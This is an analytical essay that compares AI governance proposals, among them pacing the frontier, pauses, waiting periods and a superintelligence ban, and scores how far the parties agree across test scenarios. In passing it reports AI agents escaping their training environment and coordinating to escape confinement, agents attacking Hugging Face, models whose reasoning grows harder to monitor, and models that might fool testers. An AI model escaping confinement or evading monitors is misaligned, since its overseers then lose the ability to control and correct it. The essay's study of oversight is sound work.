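Cedar's trigger fires in 12 scenarios and Dogwood's in 8. Both fire in the 6 injury scenarios, so at least one fires in 12 + 8 − 6 = 14 scenarios, and neither fires in the remaining 6.

The simplest figure is the *raw match*, the share of all scenarios in which the triggers give the same answer:

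(both + neither) ÷ all = (6 + 6) ÷ 20 = 60%.

Half of that agreement comes from cases in which nothing happened. Both parties think a model should stay online if it has harmed no one and had no near misses, but so does almost everybody. If the analyst added 20 more cases like these, the raw match would rise to 32 out of 40, or 80%, even though the parties' positions would be no closer.

The *overlap* leaves those cases out. It takes the scenarios in which either party would act and asks how often both would:

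both ÷ either = 6 ÷ 14 ≈ 43%.

Statisticians call this the Jaccard index. Adding cases where neither trigger fires doesn't change it. It doesn't show which side is more demanding, so two further shares are useful. Dogwood's trigger fires in 6 of Cedar's 12 cases (50%), and Cedar's fires in 6 of Dogwood's 8 (75%). If Cedar's trigger fired in every Dogwood case, the second share would be 100%.

Both parties acting is still not the same as both doing the same thing. They require the same act in only the 3 cases where the harm is still going on, which gives a *substantive overlap* of

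same act ÷ either = 3 ÷ 14 ≈ 21%.

Readers could dispute how strictly to define "same act", because both versions require a report in the other 3 injury cases. Counting each act separately avoids this dispute. For publishing a report, the overlap is 6 out of 14, or 43%. For taking the model offline, which is what the slogan is about, Cedar requires it in 12 cases and Dogwood in 3 of those 12, so the overlap is 25%.

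If a party left an obligation unstated, these figures would become ranges. For example, if Dogwood had said nothing about one of the 3 injury cases where the parties now differ, the substantive overlap would be between 3 out of 14 (21%) and 4 out of 14 (29%). The analyst should report both ends of the range.

The assumption about deciders also matters. Suppose Dogwood's developers report only 4 of their 8 cases, all injuries, while Cedar's regulator catches all 12 of its own. Now both act in 4 cases and at least one acts in 12, so the overlap falls from 43% to 33%. The raw match stays at 60% because the cases where both act fall from 6 to 4, while the cases where neither acts rise from 6 to 8 as Dogwood's two loss cases go unreported.

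### Why enforcement stays out of the total

Enforcement matters only after somebody fails to do what the rule requires. All 20 scenarios above concern what a developer must do, which is the same whether the penalty for refusing is a large fine or a warning letter. Including enforcement in the total would mix what a developer must do with what happens if it refuses. Dogwood has said nothing about penalties, so requiring a match on enforcement as well would cut the known substantive overlap from 21% to zero and hide the parties' agreement about what to do in 3 cases.

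Enforcement needs separate scenarios in which the developer ignores a duty that has already arisen. A daily fine begins under Cedar's version, but nobody knows what happens under Dogwood's, which is worth reporting in those words.

The total excludes legal force for a similar reason. Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas of AI governance they studied, such as incident reporting, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. They concluded that the jurisdictions had converged on the form of their provisions but not on their legal force. A combined score would probably have shown moderate agreement on everything.

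### How the choice of scenarios sways the figures

The 43% overlap depends as much on which cases are listed as on the parties' positions. Six more injuries on the list would raise the overlap to 12 out of 20, or 60%. Six more near misses would lower it to 6 out of 20, or 30%. Someone could therefore make Cedar and Dogwood seem to agree more or less than they do by choosing which cases to include, without stating anything false.

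Research on voting advice applications suggests how large the effect can be. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) used 50 policy statements that political scientists had written for a Belgian application, along with answers from 1,000 citizens and the parties. They tried a random 500,000 of the roughly 937 billion possible sets of 36 statements and recorded which party came out closest to each citizen. The share of citizens matched with the Christian Democrats and their allies ranged from 5% to 32%, depending on the set.

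Those are the extremes of half a million attempts, which averaged 16%. The standard deviation was 4.1 percentage points, and about two-thirds of the selections gave a share between 12% and 20%. A careful analyst choosing in good faith will probably get a share closer to the average than to the extremes. But an analyst with a preferred answer can shift the share considerably through the selection, and there are fewer scenarios (20) than statements (36).

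Weighting the scenarios by how likely they are may give a better guide to how often the parties would clash in practice. If near misses were ten times as common as any other kind of case, the weighted overlap would be 6 ÷ (6 + 60 + 2), or about 9%. But nobody knows how common most AI emergencies will be, and people could also disagree about the weights. When Walgrave and colleagues weighted statements by how much attention each party's manifesto gave to the issue, the average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points.

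More modestly, the analyst can publish the full list, give results for each group of scenarios as in the table above, and let each party contribute half of the cases. Real incidents also help, since nobody designed them to favour one side. For one of their tests, Dong and colleagues paraphrased 20 actual disputes over speech on American campuses. They warn that their scores are meaningful only for comparing policies tested on the same cases with the same readers. So a 43% for Cedar and Dogwood can't be compared with a 60% that somebody else found for two other parties with a different list.

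### Asking what would end support

The table and figures show where two versions differ, but not how much each party cares about the difference. Cedar might accept the developer as decider if a regulator could overrule it, but might refuse any version that left out near misses. Both parameters are marked "conflicting", even though Cedar might compromise on the decider.

The last step is therefore to ask each party whether it would still support the proposal if only one parameter changed, and to repeat the question for each parameter. Four parameters with two options each make 16 possible versions, and if a party rejects a version that changes three parameters, its answer doesn't show which of the changes it couldn't accept.

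A party can answer such questions without committing to anything, and during a negotiation it has reason to exaggerate. Its actions when someone proposed the change are better evidence. It may have voted against an amendment, paid lobbyists to remove a clause, or stayed in a coalition after losing the argument. If it has neither answered nor acted, its breaking point is unstated too.

### How the method goes wrong

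**The parties use the same words but read them differently.** In 1951 American intelligence officials agreed to describe a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls asking his colleagues on the board that approved the phrase what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, a difference they had not noticed while working on the text together.

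Language models differ in a similar way. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked five models whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. This can happen even when each model rarely dissents, because if each departed independently from the usual answer 13% of the time, at least one of the five would do so in about half of all cases (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). But for a few rules, including one about desiring only "humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85% of cases.

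Kent proposed replacing adjectives with numbers, so that "probable" would mean a 75% chance, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he never got his table adopted. A party that won't give a number for "serious risk" may still be willing to name one case that would count and one that wouldn't. In a study by He and colleagues, telling all five models to follow the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly, generally reduced disagreement, although how well it worked depended on the rule.

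It also helps to have several people apply each version to the scenarios before comparing it with another. Dong and colleagues offer a score for this. Let *x̄* be the average answer, where 1 means that the policy permits the case, 0 means that it doesn't, and a reader who can't tell counts as 0.5. Disagreement on the case is then

*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*).

If all the readers give the same definite answer, the case scores 0. If eight out of ten say yes and two say no, it scores 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. An even split scores 1. A case on which every reader is unsure also scores 1, which seems right because the text doesn't settle the question. The score for the whole version is the average over the cases.

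Language models can stand in for the readers, but only roughly. On 20 policies about campus speech, scores from simulated readers had a rank correlation of 0.48 with scores from real ones. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was did much worse. On policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, this method nearly reversed the correct ranking. People who skim a pledge for vague words may make the same mistake, so it is worth working through the cases.

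**The parties use different words for the same thing.** One bill might require a licence to train a model above a certain size, while another bans such training except by companies the regulator has approved. Their supporters could spend months attacking each other's approach, though a company would need the same permission from the same office under either bill. Mattei and Bussani described their project as a search for "analogies hidden by formal differences", which scenario tests are good at finding. They also thought that differences in rhetoric could eventually change how people apply a law. A regulator told that training is banned with exceptions may grant fewer permissions than one told to run a licensing scheme, so it is best to record the verdict as "same" but keep both wordings in the table.

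**An opening bid can be mistaken for a final position.** Cedar may ask for near misses because it expects to settle for injuries. The analyst should note whether each quotation comes from a campaign, a negotiation or a vote, and give votes the most weight. The question about withdrawing support also helps, but neither safeguard is perfect, because some parties don't know what they would settle for until they receive an offer.

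A comparison is out of date as soon as a party revises its position. Each quotation should have its own date, and an old table should stay available when a new one replaces it. An analyst who merged Amodei's September essay and his November outline into one position would lose track of what he said when. Schwab and colleagues, whose database is still changing, deposit dated copies so that readers can check the figures against the data behind them.

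**The division is too fine.** Any two people will disagree about something if the questions are detailed enough. If two parties have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each point, they have a 41% chance of agreeing on all four parameters, but only about a 7% chance with twelve sub-parameters (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07) and about 1% with twenty. An analyst who divides a proposal this finely will dismiss nearly every coalition as a sham, including the ones that work.

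One way to prevent this is to keep a distinction only if it changes what somebody must do in at least one realistic scenario. For example, it probably matters whether a report is due before or after the model returns to use, but not whether it is due in nine days or ten. Frantz and Siddiki offer three levels of detail for coding rules and base the choice on the purpose of the study. Schwab and colleagues made one record for each section of a law by default and split it only for particular reasons, such as when a section required tests at different points in a model's life. It is less work to start with broad records and split them where the scenarios give different results than to start with detailed records and merge them.

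### When to add a fifth parameter

Other features of a proposal, such as its scope, how compliance is verified, and who pays, can usually fit under the existing four parameters. A fifth is worth adding when the parties differ on it, the difference changes what happens in some scenario, and putting it under another heading would make the difference hard to see.

Scope means which companies and models the rule covers. For Cedar and Dogwood it can stay in the obligation column, since both place the duty on the model's developer. It needs its own column when parties impose similar duties on different people. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, duties fell mostly on businesses that use or buy AI systems, on online platforms, and on firms that regulators already supervised. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study had a binding rule requiring a model's developer to evaluate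 it. Two governments could therefore both require "testing of advanced AI" but have entirely different things tested.

Verification is how others can tell whether a party has done what it promised. Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a chatbot is offline, so the comparison of Cedar and Dogwood doesn't need a verification column. A promise to stop training is harder to check because training happens inside data centres that outsiders can't see into. Supporters of such a promise may agree on all four parameters and still disagree about whether to let inspectors in. Schwab and colleagues did much the same for bans, noting each one that had no provision for detecting breaches. The conditions for ending a pause can also need a column, for reasons covered in the comparison of pauses and bans.

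Who pays matters most when the cost could stop the work from going ahead. If outside testing costs $2 million per model, a large company can easily afford it, while a start-up with $5 million in the bank may have to abandon its model. Supporters who expect the state to pay and those who expect the developer to pay both want every model tested, but if developers pay, there may be fewer models to test.

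## Do those who want to "pace the frontier" want the same thing?

Amodei took the phrase "pace the frontier" from a letter he also signed. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a short statement dated July and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would need.

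The only duty in the letter is for the US government to help build tools, not yet to slow anything down. The signatories thought the world might need "the option to buy time", but left open who should use it and on what evidence.

Some signatories added personal comments, and these differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which goes well beyond the request. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to spread awareness that companies might need to coordinate, and he hoped they would start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

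Another signatory, Dean Ball, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", as Zvi quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Suppose AI now improves by 10 points a year on some scale, and automated research would raise that to 50. A cap of 30 would be a slowdown in Ball's sense, although progress would be three times as fast as it is now. Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast", and Altman that it should be slower than it otherwise could be. All three measure the slowdown against what would happen without it, so people who expect AI to improve less next year than this year have misread them.

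Limiting the speed of AI development also differs from delaying the date when AI reaches a given capability level. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written by a forecasting group a week after the letter appeared, uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. If that level is 100 points away and a company is advancing at 50 points a year, a cap of 30 points a year would delay its arrival from two years to about three years and four months. The company could arrive on the same day by stopping for sixteen months and then resuming at 50 points a year. That would satisfy a limit on the date but exceed the speed limit for two years.

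### The September essay and the replies

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down immediately, because AI's growing role in building its own successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two would be valuable if companies spent it on alignment, which means getting models to act as their developers intend.

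His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, close to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Even the third step has several versions. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to get rival powers to test models before release, and harder still to get a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anyone who replied "I agree" might have been endorsing one step, all three, or only the diagnosis.

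Altman's reply was clearest about the first step. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) printed his post, in which he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. On the second step, he and Amodei seem to differ about what has to come first. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Amodei also wanted voluntary work to begin at once, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards together while legislators work on a law. But he thought some useful kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

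Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He also pointed to his own July proposal for an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reported that companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that sharing might later become mandatory. If reviewers found major risks, the frontier companies could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

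Hassabis's plan ties the review to a launch. Amodei worried mainly about what a model does inside the company before launch. Hassabis could sincerely think Amodei was heading in the right direction and still have a plan that starts several months later.

Musk's full reply was "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*), which doesn't specify a trigger, decider, obligation or enforcement. He separately predicted that research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities. These remarks give some idea of what he might accept, but it would be a stretch to record them as a demand.

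David Sacks, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was much more definite. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his reply to Amodei and Altman, which began "go ahead". He supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He rejected almost everything else in the plan, including any suspension of antitrust law and any approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. He thought liability and the risk of losing customers already gave the companies enough reason to be careful.

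Press coverage generally placed Musk among Amodei's supporters and Sacks among his critics. But Sacks had said who should slow down, when, on whose judgment and under what pressure, and Musk hadn't. Sacks also said his support would end if the companies demanded their preferred regulation in exchange for slowing down, which he wrote would look like blackmail.

He called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, told them to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in their way, and said the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was for them "to agree not to build it". But competition authorities investigate agreements between dominant companies not to make a product, so his proposal works better if each company slows down by itself. He also doesn't seem to have wanted everyone to stop. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step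 Aside'* reported his warning that China would race ahead "if we just pause all development".

Other critics focused on the decider. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially while Anthropic was winning the race. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, reports the opposite worry from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who complained that Amodei spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. A version that satisfied Karpf by giving a regulator more power would strengthen Le Pogam's objection.

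### Amodei's November proposal

On 30 November Amodei published his outline for legislation, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for shared limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had done much of the groundwork for the shared limits. Both Pachocki and Amodei had signed the July letter, whose wording was broad enough to cover both proposals.

Amodei wants a law that covers only companies at or near the frontier and slows them with a waiting period. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

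A fixed wait affects fast development much more than slow development. Suppose a company needs 180 days to get from one model to the next. A 90-day wait would stretch this to at most 270 days, an increase of half, and probably less, because people and older models can keep working in the meantime. If AI cut the 180 days to 10, the same wait could stretch the cycle to 100 days, ten times as long. If each model must wait *W* days before helping to build the next, the company can complete no more than 365/*W* cycles a year, or about six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. This fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

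The phrase "much more capable" also matters because a company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them triggered the waiting period. A legislature could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a full waiting period, but it would need some way to measure capability.

The outline's other way to slow development is a set of capability thresholds. An agency could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He gives no values for the thresholds and would let the agency set them. This would rate as high on the delegation scale that Abbott and colleagues devised for treaties, because the agency would both set the thresholds and decide which models had passed them.

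Amodei and Sacks come closest to each other on enforcement, where both rely on liability. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every regulation. Amodei's version of enforcement includes everything in Sacks's and adds a regulator, and he explicitly rejects the view that liability alone is enough.

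### OpenAI's proposal and its yardstick

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles: that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ".

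Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came *i*th in a text of *N* tokens. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number, if the logarithms are natural ones. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

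In November Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores on a sample of company code that the models hadn't seen in training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. An upgraded model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. With natural logarithms, the perplexity falls from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2 in that range, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options.

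That uncertainty is one argument for a limit based on perplexity, because a falling score is a sign that some new ability may emerge, while a test for cyberattack skills can detect only those skills. But the same uncertainty makes the limit hard to set, since nobody knows at what score a dangerous ability will appear.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledged. One is that it leaves out gains made after pre-training, including the large gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite appearing almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected almost none of the progress between them, which is presumably why OpenAI also wants to use other evaluations.

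Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, but one company's software divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800. If the first model scores 0.76 per token, its total is 760. Dividing the same total by 800 gives the second model a score of 0.95. A limit of 0.80 would stop the first company but not the second. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character instead of per token, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

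OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on *monitorability*, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. Developers currently rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI's own tests already found "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. Without knowing where the first limit lies and how much monitorability is enough, we can't tell whether OpenAI's proposal would have held Astra back.

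Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They don't mention legislation either. Altman called it a high-level idea and said that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). ABC News reported that in September OpenAI supported mandatory national safety requirements. Given that support, it would be unfair to read the November text as a preference for voluntary limits, but the support doesn't establish that OpenAI wants these particular limits in law.

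Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals have more in common with each other than either has with Sacks's position. Both would make further progress depend on safety, and both refer to capability thresholds without giving a number. One difference is how a restriction ends. Amodei's waiting period would end on a known date unless the agency extended it, even if researchers had learned little by then. OpenAI's limit would last until developers had met a condition, which might take a week or several years.

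OpenAI's version is also stricter in one respect. Altman and Brockman want limits even on perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond human understanding, because they argue that it might then be beyond human control. A company that had fully solved safety could pass Amodei's thresholds and would only have to wait for the required periods. OpenAI's first principle might still stop that company until society decided how much smarter than people AI should be.

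### What the companies did by themselves

Both companies have also slowed down voluntarily. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, which is 16% to 23% of what Amodei wants the law to require. A company waiting that long each time could still complete up to 26 cycles a year. But the trial has a broader trigger than the proposed law. Mynavi News reported that it covers any model that raises the frontier of performance, whereas the law would cover only large jumps.

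Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller-scale research continues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise.

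OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work. Unlike Anthropic's delay, this pause followed an incident in which an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment, according to Constantin. Altman and Brockman's statement doesn't give the length of the pause or the condition for ending it.

In both cases the company decided for itself. At Anthropic, an internal Responsible Scaling Officer signs off risk assessments before more powerful training runs. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic's late-October prospectus, issued before its shares went on sale, had disclosed a delay of more than a month to strengthen protections against theft of the model. Investors who disliked the delay could refuse to buy shares, but outsiders who thought six weeks was too short had no obvious way to lengthen it.

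OpenAI has more of an outside check, at least on paper. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over the company's structure, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept full control of safety and security decisions when the company restructured, and that state attorneys general secured commitments about such decisions. The campaign says one such decision was how quickly to resume training and evaluating models that had coordinated to escape their confinement, after OpenAI had partly fixed the problem. So presumably the nonprofit could have objected to a pause that was too short, and the attorneys general could have asked why it didn't object.

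A delay for safety can look the same as a delay for any other reason. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling the result restraint. The prospectus is some evidence against this, because Anthropic gave a security reason in it a month before the essay, and false statements in a prospectus can bring legal liability. But the prospectus doesn't show that the new model would otherwise have been ready to train.

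The two companies' actions so far fit Sacks's version best. Each looked at its own models and decided to slow down without asking anyone's permission. But Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that they didn't know whether other companies were following comparable standards. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are right about how much ground a company loses by slowing down, voluntary slowdowns will tend to be short, which is a reason to want a common rule. Sacks could answer that customers and courts also punish a company for moving too fast.

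### The versions side by side

| Party and date | Trigger | Decider | Obligation: content | Obligation: force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the letter, July | Unstated | Unstated | US government supports work on tools for pacing | Request | Unstated |
| Hassabis, July | A frontier model nears launch; a slowdown is possible if reviewers find major risks | A US standards body, for the review | Companies share the model up to 30 days before launch | Voluntary at first, perhaps mandatory later | None reported |
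| Musk, September | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Sacks, September | A company's own models are "scary enough" | The company | The company slows down | Voluntary | Product liability and lost customers |
| OpenAI, November | A capability threshold, with no number | Unstated | Developers demonstrate safeguards before going further | Unstated in November; backed mandatory national rules in September | Unstated |
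| Amodei, November: waiting period | A much more capable model | An agency can extend the wait | Wait 60 to 90 days before the model helps build its successors | Law | Liability for harm; penalty for ignoring the wait not reported |
| Amodei, November: thresholds | A capability threshold, with no number, passed without matching safety | An agency | No training or deployment while a block lasts | Law | Agency's power to block, plus liability for harm |

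Musk's row can't conflict with anyone's. The clearest conflict is between Amodei and Sacks, partly because they have said enough to disagree.

### A new model on Monday morning

Suppose an American company, Elm, finishes training a model on a Monday. The model is much better at AI research than its predecessor, and its log-perplexity is 0.69, down from 0.76. Monitors that read the model's reasoning catch 60% of the misbehaviour that testers planted, down from 90% with the old model. Nobody has been hurt, and Elm's chief executive isn't worried. She wants the model to start work on its successor on Tuesday and to go on sale in eight weeks.

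Amodei's law would forbid the Tuesday start if the model counts as "much more capable". Elm could use the model for safety work but would have to wait at least 60 days to use it for other internal work. The agency might also decide, based on the monitors' results, that capability had outpaced safety, and block the model altogether. If it didn't, and the model passed the required tests, Elm could start selling it on day 56, before its own researchers could use it to build a successor. Sale and self-improvement carry different risks, and the waiting period addresses only the risks of self-improvement.

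Under Sacks's version, Elm may start on Tuesday, because its chief executive decides and she sees no danger. The July letter contains no requests for Elm. Under Hassabis's plan, Elm would share the model on about day 26, by which time it could have spent more than three weeks working on the successor. If Elm had adopted Anthropic's 14-day rule, it would hold the model back for two weeks.

OpenAI's version gives no definite answer. If the first threshold were at 0.70, Elm should have demonstrated adequate monitorability before passing it, perhaps during training, since developers can track this score during a run. OpenAI's version doesn't specify whether catching 60% would have been adequate. If the threshold were at 0.65, Elm could continue for now. Musk's three words don't settle the question either.

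So only Amodei's version clearly stops the Tuesday start, though no version would forbid Elm from choosing to wait. In the notation for duties and permissions, everyone who has taken a position accepts P(wait), meaning that Elm may wait, but they disagree about O(wait), meaning that Elm must wait.

Suppose instead that the chief executive is alarmed. She keeps the model away from its successor for 90 days, as both Sacks and Amodei would want, and an observer might conclude that they had agreed all along. But after a week she learns that a rival has a similar model and no plans to wait, so she phones the rival's chief executive to propose that they both hold off. Amodei would want the government to allow that call. Altman has said that OpenAI can get on with safety work without an antitrust exemption, but that doesn't settle whether he would join such an agreement. Sacks told the companies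 to agree not to build superintelligence, but also said that antitrust law shouldn't make an exception for a cartel. Elm's lawyers would probably advise her to end the call.

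## Do calls to pause, ban or shut down AI ask for the same action?

Amodei says pacing doesn't mean a halt in training, but other people have been asking for a halt since 2023. In March of that year, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recounts. According to further passages quoted in a draft U.S. Senate bill (2026), the signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs couldn't arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

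"Pause Giant AI Experiments" set a fairly clear obligation, since labs had to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, not just delay their release. The trigger was vaguer, because the letter included no measure of power and named no one to judge whether a new model exceeded GPT-4. It also set a minimum of six months but no condition for ending the pause.

### What the signatories had in mind

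That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, a review of the debate, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what they meant by "pause". Many of them had signed the letter, yet the organisers couldn't find one person to argue for a six-month pause. The reviewer concluded that the letter was a compromise, and that people had signed it to support one or another of the positions it compromised between. The review sorts those positions into four kinds of pause, plus the view that there should be none:

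- A *simple pause* starts now and lasts for a set time.
- A *surgical pause* starts just before AI becomes dangerous, and lasts almost as long as the leading developers' head start over less careful ones.
- A *regulatory pause* lasts until a regulator is ready to vet new models.
- A *total stop* lasts for as long as governments can sustain it.

One objection to the simple pause was that labs needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway, so a lab could have complied without changing its plans. Another was *compute overhang*, the extra computing power that builds up while nobody is using it to train larger models. Suppose a fixed budget buys 3% more computing power each month. After six months it buys about 19% more (1.03⁶ ≈ 1.19), so the first models after the pause could be somewhat larger than the last ones before it. After ten years it buys about 35 times as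 much (1.03¹²⁰ ≈ 35), and AI could advance in one alarming jump. The overhang objection is therefore weak against a short pause, but supporters of a long one need an answer to it.

David Manheim, who took part in the debate, tried to specify a pause in his essay *What's In A Pause?* He wanted countries to immediately pass laws that would ban, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body hadn't reviewed. This version has a date and a decider, which the letter lacked. It is also more lenient at first, since a lab that began training a larger model in June 2023 would have defied the letter but not Manheim's ban. *Pause For Thought* quotes him as writing afterwards that "many opponents were opposed to something different than what supporters were interested in suggesting".

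### Stopping when a test fails

A surgical pause requires someone to recognise the right moment. In a *conditional pause*, test results mostly determine the timing. Developers test each model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other computers. If a model exceeds a set threshold, they stop making it more capable until they can show that the ability won't lead to harm.

An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued for this conditional pause in the debate. The researcher said that waiting would give safety researchers more advanced models to study, an advantage Amodei later cited too, and that a conditional pause would be easier to agree on because nobody would have to give up work already under way.

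People who want a pause "before AI becomes dangerous" can disagree by years about when it should begin, mainly because they disagree about whether a test would catch the danger in time. Someone who thinks a model could fool its testers, or do serious harm during the test, has good reason to want a total stop well before models are that capable. But people who trust the tests will see such an early stop as a waste of the most useful months for research.

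If only one company stops, its rivals can overtake it. *Coordinated Pausing* examines how frontier developers could pause together if one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous model. One company's finding would then create duties for the others, so it matters who makes the finding. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance in a given year of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%, and each false alarm stops all five. A company that had fallen behind might also be quick to report danger in its own model, because its rivals would have to pause too. A shared outside assessor would reduce both problems, but the companies would have to agree on the assessor.

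### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025, a statement signed by tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would apply immediately, even though nobody had yet built superintelligence. A signatory who considers every frontier training run a step in developing superintelligence would stop them all, while another might allow them until superintelligence is close.

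Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, worked out one version in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would apply years before superintelligence was close. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

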